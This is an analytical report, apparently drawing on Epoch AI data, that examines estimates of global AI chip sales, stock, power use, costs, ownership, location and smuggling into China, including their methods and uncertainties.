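Epoch AI expected the missing sales to have a minimal effect on the growth rate, but its table shows that the three companies other than Nvidia and Google have a larger share than it assumed. A line fitted to Nvidia's and Google's sales alone gives 3.5-fold growth up to September 2025, compared with 3.9-fold for all five companies. The true rate for the five is probably between these. It would be 3.5-fold if the other three companies' share of sales was constant, and higher if their share was smaller in 2022 and 2023.

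Starting in 2024 avoids this problem because the table covers all five designers from then on. This is a good reason to prefer the October figure, even if the 2023 surge isn't a concern.

Errors in the chip counts affect estimated growth only if the percentage error changes over time. If every quarter were 10% too low, the line would move down but keep the same slope. The possible undercount of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would affect growth, because Blackwell sales began in late 2024. Raising the Blackwell count to match Jensen Huang's figure of 3 million would increase growth since 2024 from 2.7-fold to about 2.9-fold. The 90% intervals don't include this kind of error, because they treat the quarterly totals as exact and reflect only how far those totals lie from the line.

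### Whether growth is still slowing

Epoch AI reports some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. With so few quarters of data, one or two unusually weak ones can look like a change in the trend.

A gap between chip generations could also produce the same pattern. When a new generation arrives, each dollar suddenly buys more computing power, so sales in H100e jump. Once most buyers have switched, that source of growth runs out, and sales grow only as fast as spending until the next generation. This already happened once, between Hopper and Blackwell:

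| Change in quarterly sales | Growth in H100e | Main Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| First to second quarter of 2024 | 21% | Hopper |
| Second to third quarter of 2024 | 22% | Hopper |
| Third to fourth quarter of 2024 | 40% | Hopper, with the first Blackwells |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 to first quarter of 2025 | 43% | Blackwell overtakes Hopper |
| First to second quarter of 2025 | 12% | Blackwell |
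| Second to third quarter of 2025 | 28% | Blackwell |
| Third to fourth quarter of 2025 | about 21% | Blackwell |

The last row uses the corrected count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and the later sales figures for the end of 2025. Growth in mid-2024 was about 22% a quarter, or 2.2-fold a year, but sales then doubled in six months. An observer judging by the mid-2024 rate might have wrongly concluded that the boom was fading.

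Rubin sales came too late to affect the October revision, so the most recent quarters it covers fall late in the Blackwell generation. Google was at a different point in its chip cycle. Bogaart and colleagues write that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter, which helped sustain the 2.5-fold growth. When new chips from Nvidia and Google arrive at different times, the world total grows more smoothly than Nvidia's sales, but Nvidia is large enough that its cycle is still visible in the total.

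The quarters from late 2026 onward should help show whether the weak quarters were a lull or part of a lasting slowdown. If growth rises well above 2.5-fold a year as Rubin replaces Blackwell, they were probably a lull. If Rubin takes over and growth stays at 2.5-fold or below, a lasting slowdown becomes much more likely. Until then, 2.5-fold is the best single figure for recent annual growth, and the evidence for a slower current rate is weak.

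### Growth in sales and growth in the stock

Epoch AI fitted its trend line to quarterly chip sales, although its January headline says that "computing capacity" is doubling, which sounds like all the chips in existence. The total stock of chips grows at the same rate as sales only if sales have grown steadily for a long time.

The example below starts with a stock of 1 million H100e. Sales triple each year until year 3 and double each year after that. No chips fail.

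| Year | Sales (million H100e) | Growth in sales | Stock at year-end (million H100e) | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 18 | 3.0 | 27 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 36 | 2.0 | 63 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 72 | 2.0 | 135 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 144 | 2.0 | 279 | 2.1 |

While sales triple each year, the stock also triples. When sales begin to only double each year, the stock's growth slows more gradually, approaching 2-fold over the next few years. The stock would keep growing even if sales stayed flat. If year 4 had repeated year 3's sales of 18 million, the stock would still have risen from 27 to 45 million.

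Missing early data makes the stock appear to grow faster than it did. If we leave out the first million H100e, the year-end totals become 2, 8 and 26 million, so the stock appears to grow 4-fold and then 3.3-fold, although sales are unchanged.

Both effects appear in Epoch AI's data. In the year to September 2025, quarterly sales grew 2.9-fold and the stock grew 3.3-fold. The 3.3 matches the January growth rate by coincidence, since it measures something else over a different period.

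The missing early chips have a large effect on growth rates measured over longer periods. The database has only 0.28 million H100e at the end of 2022 and about 20.5 million at the end of 2025, which is 4.2-fold growth a year. Adding the roughly one-third of a million H100e sold before 2022 to both totals lowers this to 3.2-fold a year, because it more than doubles the 2022 total but hardly changes the 2025 one.

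In Epoch AI's older series on Nvidia chips, total computing power had grown an average of 2.3-fold a year since 2019. That average includes the 2023 surge, so growth must have been slower than 2.3-fold in some other years. By this standard, 2.5-fold growth is still fast.

More recently, total computing power and sales have grown at similar rates. Li found that the world's computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold. The 2.6-fold figure is consistent with sales growing 2.5-fold and growth in the total still slowing toward that rate.

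The growth rate also determines how new the world's chips are. When sales and the stock both grow 2.5-fold a year, 60% of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old and 84% is less than two years old. At 3.3-fold, these shares would be 70% and 91%. Epoch AI says it has not extended its data further back partly because the last two years of sales would dominate the stock even if chips lasted forever.

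### More spending and more computing power per dollar

Sales in H100e can grow because companies spend more on chips or because each dollar buys more computing power. Epoch AI attributes the growth since 2024 to both larger volumes and more powerful chips. The two factors multiply:

growth in computing power = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar

In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated computing power per dollar by dividing the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. It had risen 49% a year since the start of 2023, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. If that rate also held for the period since 2024, spending would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49) for computing power to grow 2.5-fold.

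Computing power per dollar improved very unevenly around the average. It rose only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the money went to H100s, and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Spending, by contrast, grew quickly at first and then more slowly, from $39 billion in 2023 to $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars.

| Growth factor | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
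|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Computing power per dollar, by Epoch AI's measure | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Computing power, by the same measure | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| H100e sold | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| H100e per dollar | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The last two rows are calculated from the January table, using the corrected Trainium2 count and the later end-of-2025 figures. They leave out Amazon's older chips, for which Epoch AI has no price. The H100e figures for 2025 are lower because Epoch AI measures performance per dollar with total processing performance, which counts the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic. The 1.7 is therefore the right figure for separating growth in H100e into its two parts, rather than the 1.9.

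The 3.1-fold rise in spending in 2024 is somewhat too high, because the 2023 figure leaves out AMD, Amazon and Huawei. For Nvidia and Google alone, the increase is about 2.7-fold. Nvidia's compute revenue, which doesn't depend on any estimate of chip prices, grew by a similar factor of 2.6 from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Growth in 2024 came mostly from higher spending, while in 2025 better chips contributed about as much as spending did. Part of the improvement in performance per dollar came from a change in which chips were bought, rather than from chips getting cheaper. Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in Epoch AI's data, so the average rises whenever TPUs gain a larger share of spending. But that comparison overstates the TPU's advantage, because Epoch AI uses the price Google pays Broadcom for a TPU and the price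 customers pay Nvidia for an H100, which includes Nvidia's high margin.

Epoch AI also uses one fixed price for each chip except the H100 and H200, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The estimate would therefore not reflect a price cut by Nvidia late in the B200's life, or a price increase caused by more expensive memory.

Spending may again have accounted for more of the growth in 2026. Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to October was 2.1 times what it had been a year earlier. If spending on all chips grew that fast while computing power grew 2.5-fold, computing power per dollar rose only about 20%. The calculation is rough because the revenue includes networking and the 2.5-fold rate is an average since 2024. But a small gain is normal late in a chip generation, and it suggests that any recent slowing came from slower improvement in chips rather than weaker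 demand.

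## From chips sold to computing that can be used

A chip enters Epoch AI's total when its designer sells it. But it does no work until someone builds it into a server, installs the server in a data center and supplies enough electricity and cooling. Even then, it rarely reaches its rated speed, so the total overstates the computing that people can use.

Epoch AI tries to count chips at delivery, when they are ready to install. In Epoch AI's methodology, the evidence for each designer comes from a slightly different stage:

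| Designer | What the figure counts | How it may differ from delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD | Chips that have brought in revenue | Some are still with server makers |
| Google | Chips that Broadcom has made and sold to Google | Probably little |
| Amazon | Chips that have "landed", in Amazon's word | May leave out delivered chips awaiting installation |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates of shipments or production | May include chips Huawei has not yet delivered |
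| Cambricon | Units sold, according to its annual report | Probably little |

Many customers buy their servers from companies such as Dell, so Nvidia can receive revenue for a chip well before the chip reaches a data center.

### How many chips are not yet running

When Epoch AI works out which chips a new data center contains, it assumes that they went on sale one quarter earlier. If the total grows by a constant factor each year, the share already running is:

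share running = yearly growth factor^(−delay in years)

If computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, 93% of the total is running when installation takes one month, 80% when it takes a quarter and 63% when it takes half a year. Actual sales give a similar result. Companies had bought about 20.5 million H100e by the end of 2025, 4.5 million of it in the last quarter, so a one-quarter delay leaves about 16 million running.

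A correction of a fifth of the total is larger than most of the errors in the chip counts, and it is more than the change "on the margin" that Epoch AI says such delays may cause. The delay matters less for growth, because the number of chips running grows as fast as the number sold unless the delay gets longer or shorter.

One quarter may be too long an estimate of the delay between sale and use for the best-prepared buyers. Kerravala reports that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, which implies that the first Blackwell racks took about two months. Smaller companies, and those still waiting for a building, probably take longer.

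### Electricity for the chips

Epoch AI calculates electric power from thermal design power (TDP), which is roughly the most power a chip can draw continuously:

total power = sum over all chip models of (number of chips × TDP)

For example, 4.31 million H100s and H200s at 700 watts each come to 3.0 gigawatts (GW). The table shows the same calculation for the chips in Epoch AI's January 2026 data, using the later count of 1.4 million Trainium2s. It also gives the cost of the chips.

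| Chips | Number (millions) | TDP (watts) | Total power (GW) | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 4.31 | 700 | 3.01 | 108 |
| B200 | 1.60 | 1,200 | 1.92 | 59 |
| B300 | 0.94 | 1,400 | 1.31 | 40 |
| H20 | 1.50 | 400 | 0.60 | 18 |
| Other Nvidia | 1.13 | 400–700 | 0.49 | 16 |
| TPU v6e | 2.26 | 380 | 0.86 | 9 |
| Other TPUs | 3.40 | 175–960 | 1.06 | 12 |
| Trainium2 | 1.40 | 500 | 0.70 | 6 |
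| AMD Instinct | 0.79 | 500–1,400 | 0.62 | 10 |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.25 | 400–700 | 0.70 | 22 |
| Total | 18.6 | | 11.3 | 300 |

With the original Trainium2 count, the total was 11.8 GW, or 10.9 GW for chips sold through September 2025. This fits the "over 10 GW" in the January announcement. The data don't include a TDP for Amazon's older chips, but even if there were a million of them and each drew as much as a Trainium2, they would add only 0.5 GW. Adding the late-2025 sales missing from the January data brings the total to about 13 GW at the end of the year.

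Electric power grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips are more efficient. An H100 draws 700 watts, while a B300 draws about 550 watts per H100e, a B200 about 475 and a TPU v6e about 410. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single data center doubles every ten months, while the record for computing power doubles every seven. A forecast that applied the 2.5-fold growth rate to electricity would therefore be too high.

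### From chips to whole data centers

Servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment, and the building needs cooling. To include the rest of the computing equipment, Epoch AI first multiplies chip power by 1.74, a figure based on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. It then multiplies the result, called IT power, by 1.2 for hyperscalers or 1.4 for most others to include cooling and other building systems.

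A 1,200-watt B200 therefore needs about 2,090 watts of IT power and 2,500 to 2,900 watts in total. That is 2.1 to 2.4 times the chip's own power, close to the "roughly twice" in Epoch AI's description of the sales data. In a separate estimate in January 2026, Epoch AI used a factor of 2.5. For 11.3 GW of chips, a factor of 2 gives a total of 23 GW and 2.5 gives 28 GW. Anyone quoting a total for whole data centers should therefore give the factor too.

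These choices explain why Epoch AI could compare the same chips with both a city and a state:

| | New York City comparison | New York State comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI power | Over 10 GW | Chip power × 2.5, about 30 GW |
| What it covers | Chips only, at full power | Whole data centers, at full power |
| New York's power | Average use, about 5 GW | Peak use, about 31 GW |

Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, but the one with the state is better because it uses peak demand, which is the right match for the chips' maximum power draw. The one with the city uses average demand. Epoch AI puts New York City's peak demand at 11 GW, about what the chips would have drawn at full power.

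A state's electricity demand peaks only briefly, while AI data centers typically draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, so equal peaks don't mean equal electricity use over a year. Both comparisons also assume that every chip sold is installed.

In July 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI was using tens of gigawatts worldwide, still comparable to New York State's peak. The delay between sale and installation can explain why the comparison hadn't changed after six months of rapid growth. The January comparison included chips that were not yet running, so part of the growth in power use since then only brought it up to the level already counted in January. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips sold by the end of March would draw about 16 GW, or 33 to 38 GW with the rest of the data center.

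### What the cost figures cover

The $300 billion in the table is what buyers paid for the chips. According to Epoch AI, this figure leaves out the cost of servers, networks and buildings. Purchases reached about $50 billion in July–September 2025, which fits the announcement's "tens of billions of dollars per quarter".

Epoch AI's cost for an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit, while its cost for a Trainium2, about $4,000, is an estimate of what the chip costs Amazon. Nvidia therefore accounts for 80% of the total cost but only 65% of the computing power.

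Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Of this, $26 billion pays for servers and networks, and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility connections. A gigawatt of total power costs only about $30 billion because it supports less computing equipment, so confusing the two measures would change a budget by more than a quarter.

The chips' share of the $38 billion follows from the figures above:

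- One gigawatt of IT power supports 1 billion ÷ (1,200 × 1.74), or about 479,000 B200s.
- At $37,000 each, the chips cost $17.7 billion.
- The full cost is therefore about 2.1 times the cost of the chips.

The same calculation for the B300 also gives $17.7 billion, because its price and power are both about 16% higher. This supports Epoch AI's view that the cost per watt of AI chips has hardly changed over time, at least for these two chips.

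Epoch AI uses the $38 billion rate whatever chips a site contains, so it probably overstates the cost of data centers filled with Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainiums. A gigawatt of IT power supports about 1.5 million TPU v6es, which cost only $6 billion. Servers and networking equipment are unlikely to account for the other $20 billion that the rate includes for computing hardware.

### Counting installed chips from satellite images

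Epoch AI's survey of AI data centers is the best evidence on installed capacity because it starts from buildings instead of sales. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites, which Epoch AI estimated held 44% of the world's AI computing power. By 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

Researchers find AI data centers through news, permits and satellite images. These data centers need so much cooling that the equipment usually stands outside, where a satellite can photograph it. The researchers count the cooling units, estimate each unit's capacity from its size and fans, and calculate how much IT power the cooling could support. They estimate the number of chips by dividing that figure by the power each chip needs. When a company has disclosed its chip count, they use that instead.

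Epoch AI's model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling for a Google building in Omaha, based on its seven cooling towers with two fans each. This almost exactly matches the capacity in a permit. In other comparisons, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on these cases, so errors elsewhere may be larger. When the researchers first misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

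By late November, the survey had grown to 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other systems, according to Epoch AI. The five largest sites average about 0.91 kilowatts of IT power per H100e. At that rate, the 99 sites would hold about 17 million H100e, more than Epoch AI's January total for the whole world. The true number may be lower, since smaller sites often have older and less efficient chips.

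If 17 million is 46% of the total, about 37 million H100e were installed worldwide. At the same share, 20.4 GW would imply 44 GW for all AI data centers at full power, or 27 to 35 GW on average. These figures are rough, and the interval for the survey's share would allow 26 to 68 GW at full power.

The survey can't confirm the sales total, because Epoch AI uses that total to calculate the survey's 46% share. If the sales total were too high, the share would be too low. Epoch AI also relies partly on its estimates of who owns which chips to decide what a building contains.

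Some of the other 54% of computing power may be in use at data centers the survey didn't count. The survey mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, covers the United States better than other countries, and misses many sites under 100 megawatts. Other chips are surely awaiting installation, but the survey can't distinguish the two groups.

### Chips waiting for power or buildings

Companies rarely disclose how many of their chips are in storage, so most of the evidence concerns delays to data centers. The International Energy Agency's summary *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes tightening bottlenecks and a scramble for solutions, even as data centers' electricity demand rose 17% that year. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW operating in the United States in April 2026, out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029.

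The plans alone are weak evidence of delay, since most Stargate sites were never due to open by then. A better test is to compare Epoch AI's June 2026 site forecasts with its list of the largest sites in late November.

| Site | June forecast | Late November |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million H100e by July | 1.48 million |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million by 1 November | 1.02 million |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 by late June | 818,000 |
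| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 by mid-June | 769,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 million by October | 770,000 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990,000 by mid-November | Not in the top five, so at most 769,000 |

Four of the six sites had reached their forecasts or come within 1%, although some may have done so late. Prometheus and Cedar Rapids were well short of theirs. Changes to Epoch AI's assumptions about the chips at these sites could explain part of the difference.

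When a building is late, chips may not be waiting for it, because a company can postpone deliveries, rent space elsewhere or send the chips to another site. The missing capacity at Prometheus and Cedar Rapids is at least 450,000 H100e, a little over 1% of the world's installed total. Even if all the missing chips had already arrived, these two delays would matter much less than the usual three months between sale and use.

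### How much work the chips do in a year

Once a chip is running, its output depends on its utilization. Over a year, this combines two things:

yearly utilization = share of time working × share of peak speed while working

A chip that works 75% of the time at 40% of its peak speed has a yearly utilization of 30%. Electricity use is a poor guide to utilization, because a chip also draws power while it waits for data from memory. A data center can therefore use 70% of its power capacity while its chips do far less than 70% of their rated arithmetic. Nvidia's statement that its installed chips were fully utilized probably meant that customers were using all of them, not that the chips were running at peak speed.

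At 30% utilization, 15 million H100e would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ 8-bit operations in a year:

15 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 31.5 million seconds × 0.30 = 2.8 × 10²⁹

The 30% is an assumption. The result would be 1.9 × 10²⁹ with 20% and 3.7 × 10²⁹ with 40%. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of chips for the year, although the number running grew quickly in 2026.

For comparison, Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, as its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). The year's total is about 2,800 times that figure. This does not mean that the world could train 2,800 such models a year, because many chips are busy answering users' requests and the chips belong to many different companies. A large training run also needs thousands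 of chips with fast links between them, which scattered chips lack. Developers also need computing power for experiments and failed runs, which a count of the operations in the final run leaves out.

Most chips process 16-bit numbers at about half their 8-bit speed, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations that partly uses 16-bit numbers takes up more of the total than the division gives.

A single site is a more realistic unit for this comparison. At 30% utilization, the 1.48 million H100e at Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ 8-bit operations in about 32 hours. A real run would probably take longer, because it is hard to keep so many chips working efficiently on one model. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 20 days at the same utilization.

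## Dividing the total by owner, user and country

The same chip can count toward one company when the total is divided by owner and another when it is divided by user. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, but cloud companies owned virtually all of it. A Trainium2 chip in New Carlisle, Indiana, for example, counts toward Amazon by owner, Anthropic by user and the United States by country.

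Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) covers only ownership, and separate databases cover users and countries. Adding their figures together would count the same chips several times.

In 2026 Anthropic also began renting computing power from SpaceX. It is buying TPUs directly too, and will both own and use those chips when they arrive. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of 1 GW of TPU capacity for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 TPU v7s, or 10 to 20% of the year's TPU production.

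### Who owns the chips

Up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainiums to Amazon and all Huawei chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many large buyers and often sells to them through server makers.

Nvidia regularly tells investors that its largest customers provide about half of its data-center revenue, but it doesn't always mean the same group of customers. Epoch AI takes "large cloud service providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to mean those four plus Meta. If the four cloud companies provide 50%, all five provide about 60%, so confusing the two groups would cause a large error.

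Epoch AI divides the revenue within the group using estimates from Bloomberg and Omdia. It then adjusts the shares for 2025 to fit Nvidia's disclosures and each company's capital spending.

| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-center revenue through 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

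Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share because keeping it at 11% would have meant that Nvidia chips took up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That seemed implausible for a company spending heavily on AI.

A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because hyperscalers pay less per chip. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, their share of chips is larger than their share of revenue by this factor:

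(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50% and a discount of 5 to 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06.

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

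Epoch AI's newsletter first put the hyperscalers' share at "about two-thirds", up from about 60%. A correction on 15 April 2026 probably explains why that is lower than 71%. The owner database's "Other" category should contain only what remains after subtracting the named owners, but Epoch AI had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, so they appeared under both Oracle and "Other". This inflated the total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. The five companies' 14.6 million H100e is 71% of the correct total of 20.5 million, but 68% of the inflated 21.5 million. The error did not affect the sales database, which is the safer source for a world total.

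CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, was the largest known owner outside the hyperscalers, with about 852,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimated this from the power capacity CoreWeave reports. The chip count implied about $4.9 billion in revenue for 2025, close to the actual $5.1 billion. The AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100e. That number comes mainly from data centers already operating, while the hyperscalers' numbers come from sales, so the comparison slightly understates xAI's size.

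The rest of "Other" is mostly smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", meaning projects with support from governments outside the United States. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that companies seem to own most of them.

### Who uses the chips

AI developers don't publish how many chips they use. The latest estimates, from September 2026, are for the end of 2025 and include chips used for research, training and inference.

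| Developer | H100e used | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
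| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Data centers |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that it used 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales about one quarter earlier. This gives about 920 H100e per megawatt. The main risk is that OpenAI's figures include cooling, which Epoch AI gives a 10% chance and which would mean OpenAI had fewer chips than estimated.

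OpenAI's spending can be used to check the estimate from power figures. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, enough to rent 1.64 million H100e at typical prices. The two methods agree less closely for 2024, when spending gives 506,000 H100e and power gives 384,000.

For Anthropic, the estimate relies on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2s used about half of this power. They deliver fewer H100e per megawatt than the rest of Anthropic's chips, so the average is 865:

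1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW = 1.19 million H100e

Anthropic's reported spending of $6.8 billion in 2025 suggests a lower number. It was 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo puts Anthropic's computing power at 74% of OpenAI's. If computing power were proportional to spending, Anthropic would have had about 730,000 H100e, below the 90% interval. But Trainiums and TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia chips, and Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year. New Carlisle alone had an estimated 470,000 H100e, which also makes such a low total unlikely.

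Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs share their parent companies' chips with cloud customers, advertising and other products. For DeepMind, the calculation is:

4.98 million H100e owned × 69% running × 46% used by DeepMind = 1.58 million

Google's finance chief said that about half of its AI computing went to Google Cloud. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, an average of 46%. For Meta, it assumes a share of about half, with a range of 33 to 80%, and calls this assumption "pretty rough".

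These intervals are too wide to rank the developers confidently. If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI used more than DeepMind. Epoch AI writes that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI", but the same calculation gives about a 92% chance that it was behind at all. The ranking may also have changed since, because OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026 and Anthropic was adding capacity quickly.

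It is more certain that these five developers used a minority of the chips sold. The central estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 30% of the 20.5 million sold by the end of 2025. Even the upper ends of all five intervals add up to 43%. As shares of the roughly 16 million H100e already running, these totals are 38% and 55%, which is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably had less than half.

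### Where the chips are

On 27 October 2026, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced a database that estimates which countries the chips end up in. It combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

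Customs records are useful here because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (Yam News, 2026), and most chips therefore cross a border on their way to a data center. Chips from Chinese factories don't, so the database needs production estimates for companies such as Huawei.

The US share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News. China had about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip was about half as fast as the average elsewhere. One reason is the export-limited H20. H100e understates how useful the H20 is for inference, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes, so China's share of inference capacity is probably higher than 10%.

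Shares by location differ from shares by owner because companies put chips abroad. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI, all American, owned nearly 80% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, while 72% was located in the United States. The two figures cover slightly different periods, but American companies clearly own many chips in other countries.

The earlier *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that 75% of computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. China's share did not necessarily fall from 15% to 10%, because the study covered a sample of known large systems, while the import database tries to cover all AI chips. Lists of known systems are also particularly incomplete for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on such systems and advised readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

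Lists of large data centers can mislead in the same way. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the more than 60 sites in Epoch AI's July 2026 survey. That is 5% of the sites, but it is a poor measure of China's share of computing power.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

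The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with court cases and press investigations into diverted or missing chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up about 90% of that, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Most of the allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduces the total. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks investigators have detected.

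Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. If all the allegations were true, a detection rate of 80% would mean about 375,000 smuggled H100e, while 10% would mean 3 million. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The main text gives the range as 10–80% but a note gives 10–60%, so anyone rebuilding the model would need to check the code.

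The other calculation starts with sellers inside China:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through sellers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers each handle about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82% of smuggled chips go through them. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. The agreement is encouraging, but both ranges are so wide that they would overlap even if the medians were much further apart.

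A ChinaTalk analyst had earlier estimated 452,000 H100e. That estimate is only partly independent support, because it and Epoch AI's seller calculation both build on a 2024 model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

Trade data provides better independent evidence. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100e. The gap doesn't prove that the servers contained restricted chips, but if they did, this one route would account for about a quarter of the central estimate. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and corporate data to identify other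 routes, including purchases by universities.

The real total may be in the upper part of Epoch AI's range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 920 H100e per megawatt, that is about 1.4 million H100e, and it could be 2 million or more if the 1.5 GW covers only the chips' own power. This estimate dates from December 2026, so it may include a year of smuggling that Epoch AI's does not.

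### How the shares enter policy debates

Smuggling estimates are now part of the case for location verification, which would let regulators check where a chip is. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* introduces a report on the subject by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology with an estimate that smugglers took "over 450,000" advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This is close to Epoch AI's median of 466,000, but the word "over" makes a central estimate sound like a minimum, when Epoch AI's interval starts at 211,000.

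The US government has also acted on evidence about smuggling routes. After reports linked Chinese imports of restricted chips to companies in Malaysia and Singapore, it began requiring licenses on 16 November 2026 for chip shipments to those two countries, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that restricting sales of powerful chips to China is the best way to maximize the US advantage in the short term. How large legal sales look depends on whether they are compared with the world's computing power or China's. The roughly 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock at the end of 2025 equaled only 3% of the world's total, but selling them all to China would have raised China's total by about 40%, if that total includes the central estimate of smuggled chips.

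Applicants for H200 export licenses must show that the exports won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to US customers. Epoch AI offers its data on chip components as a way to test this. The data can show how much memory and packaging the exported chips would need and how scarce those parts are, but not what manufacturers would otherwise have made with them.

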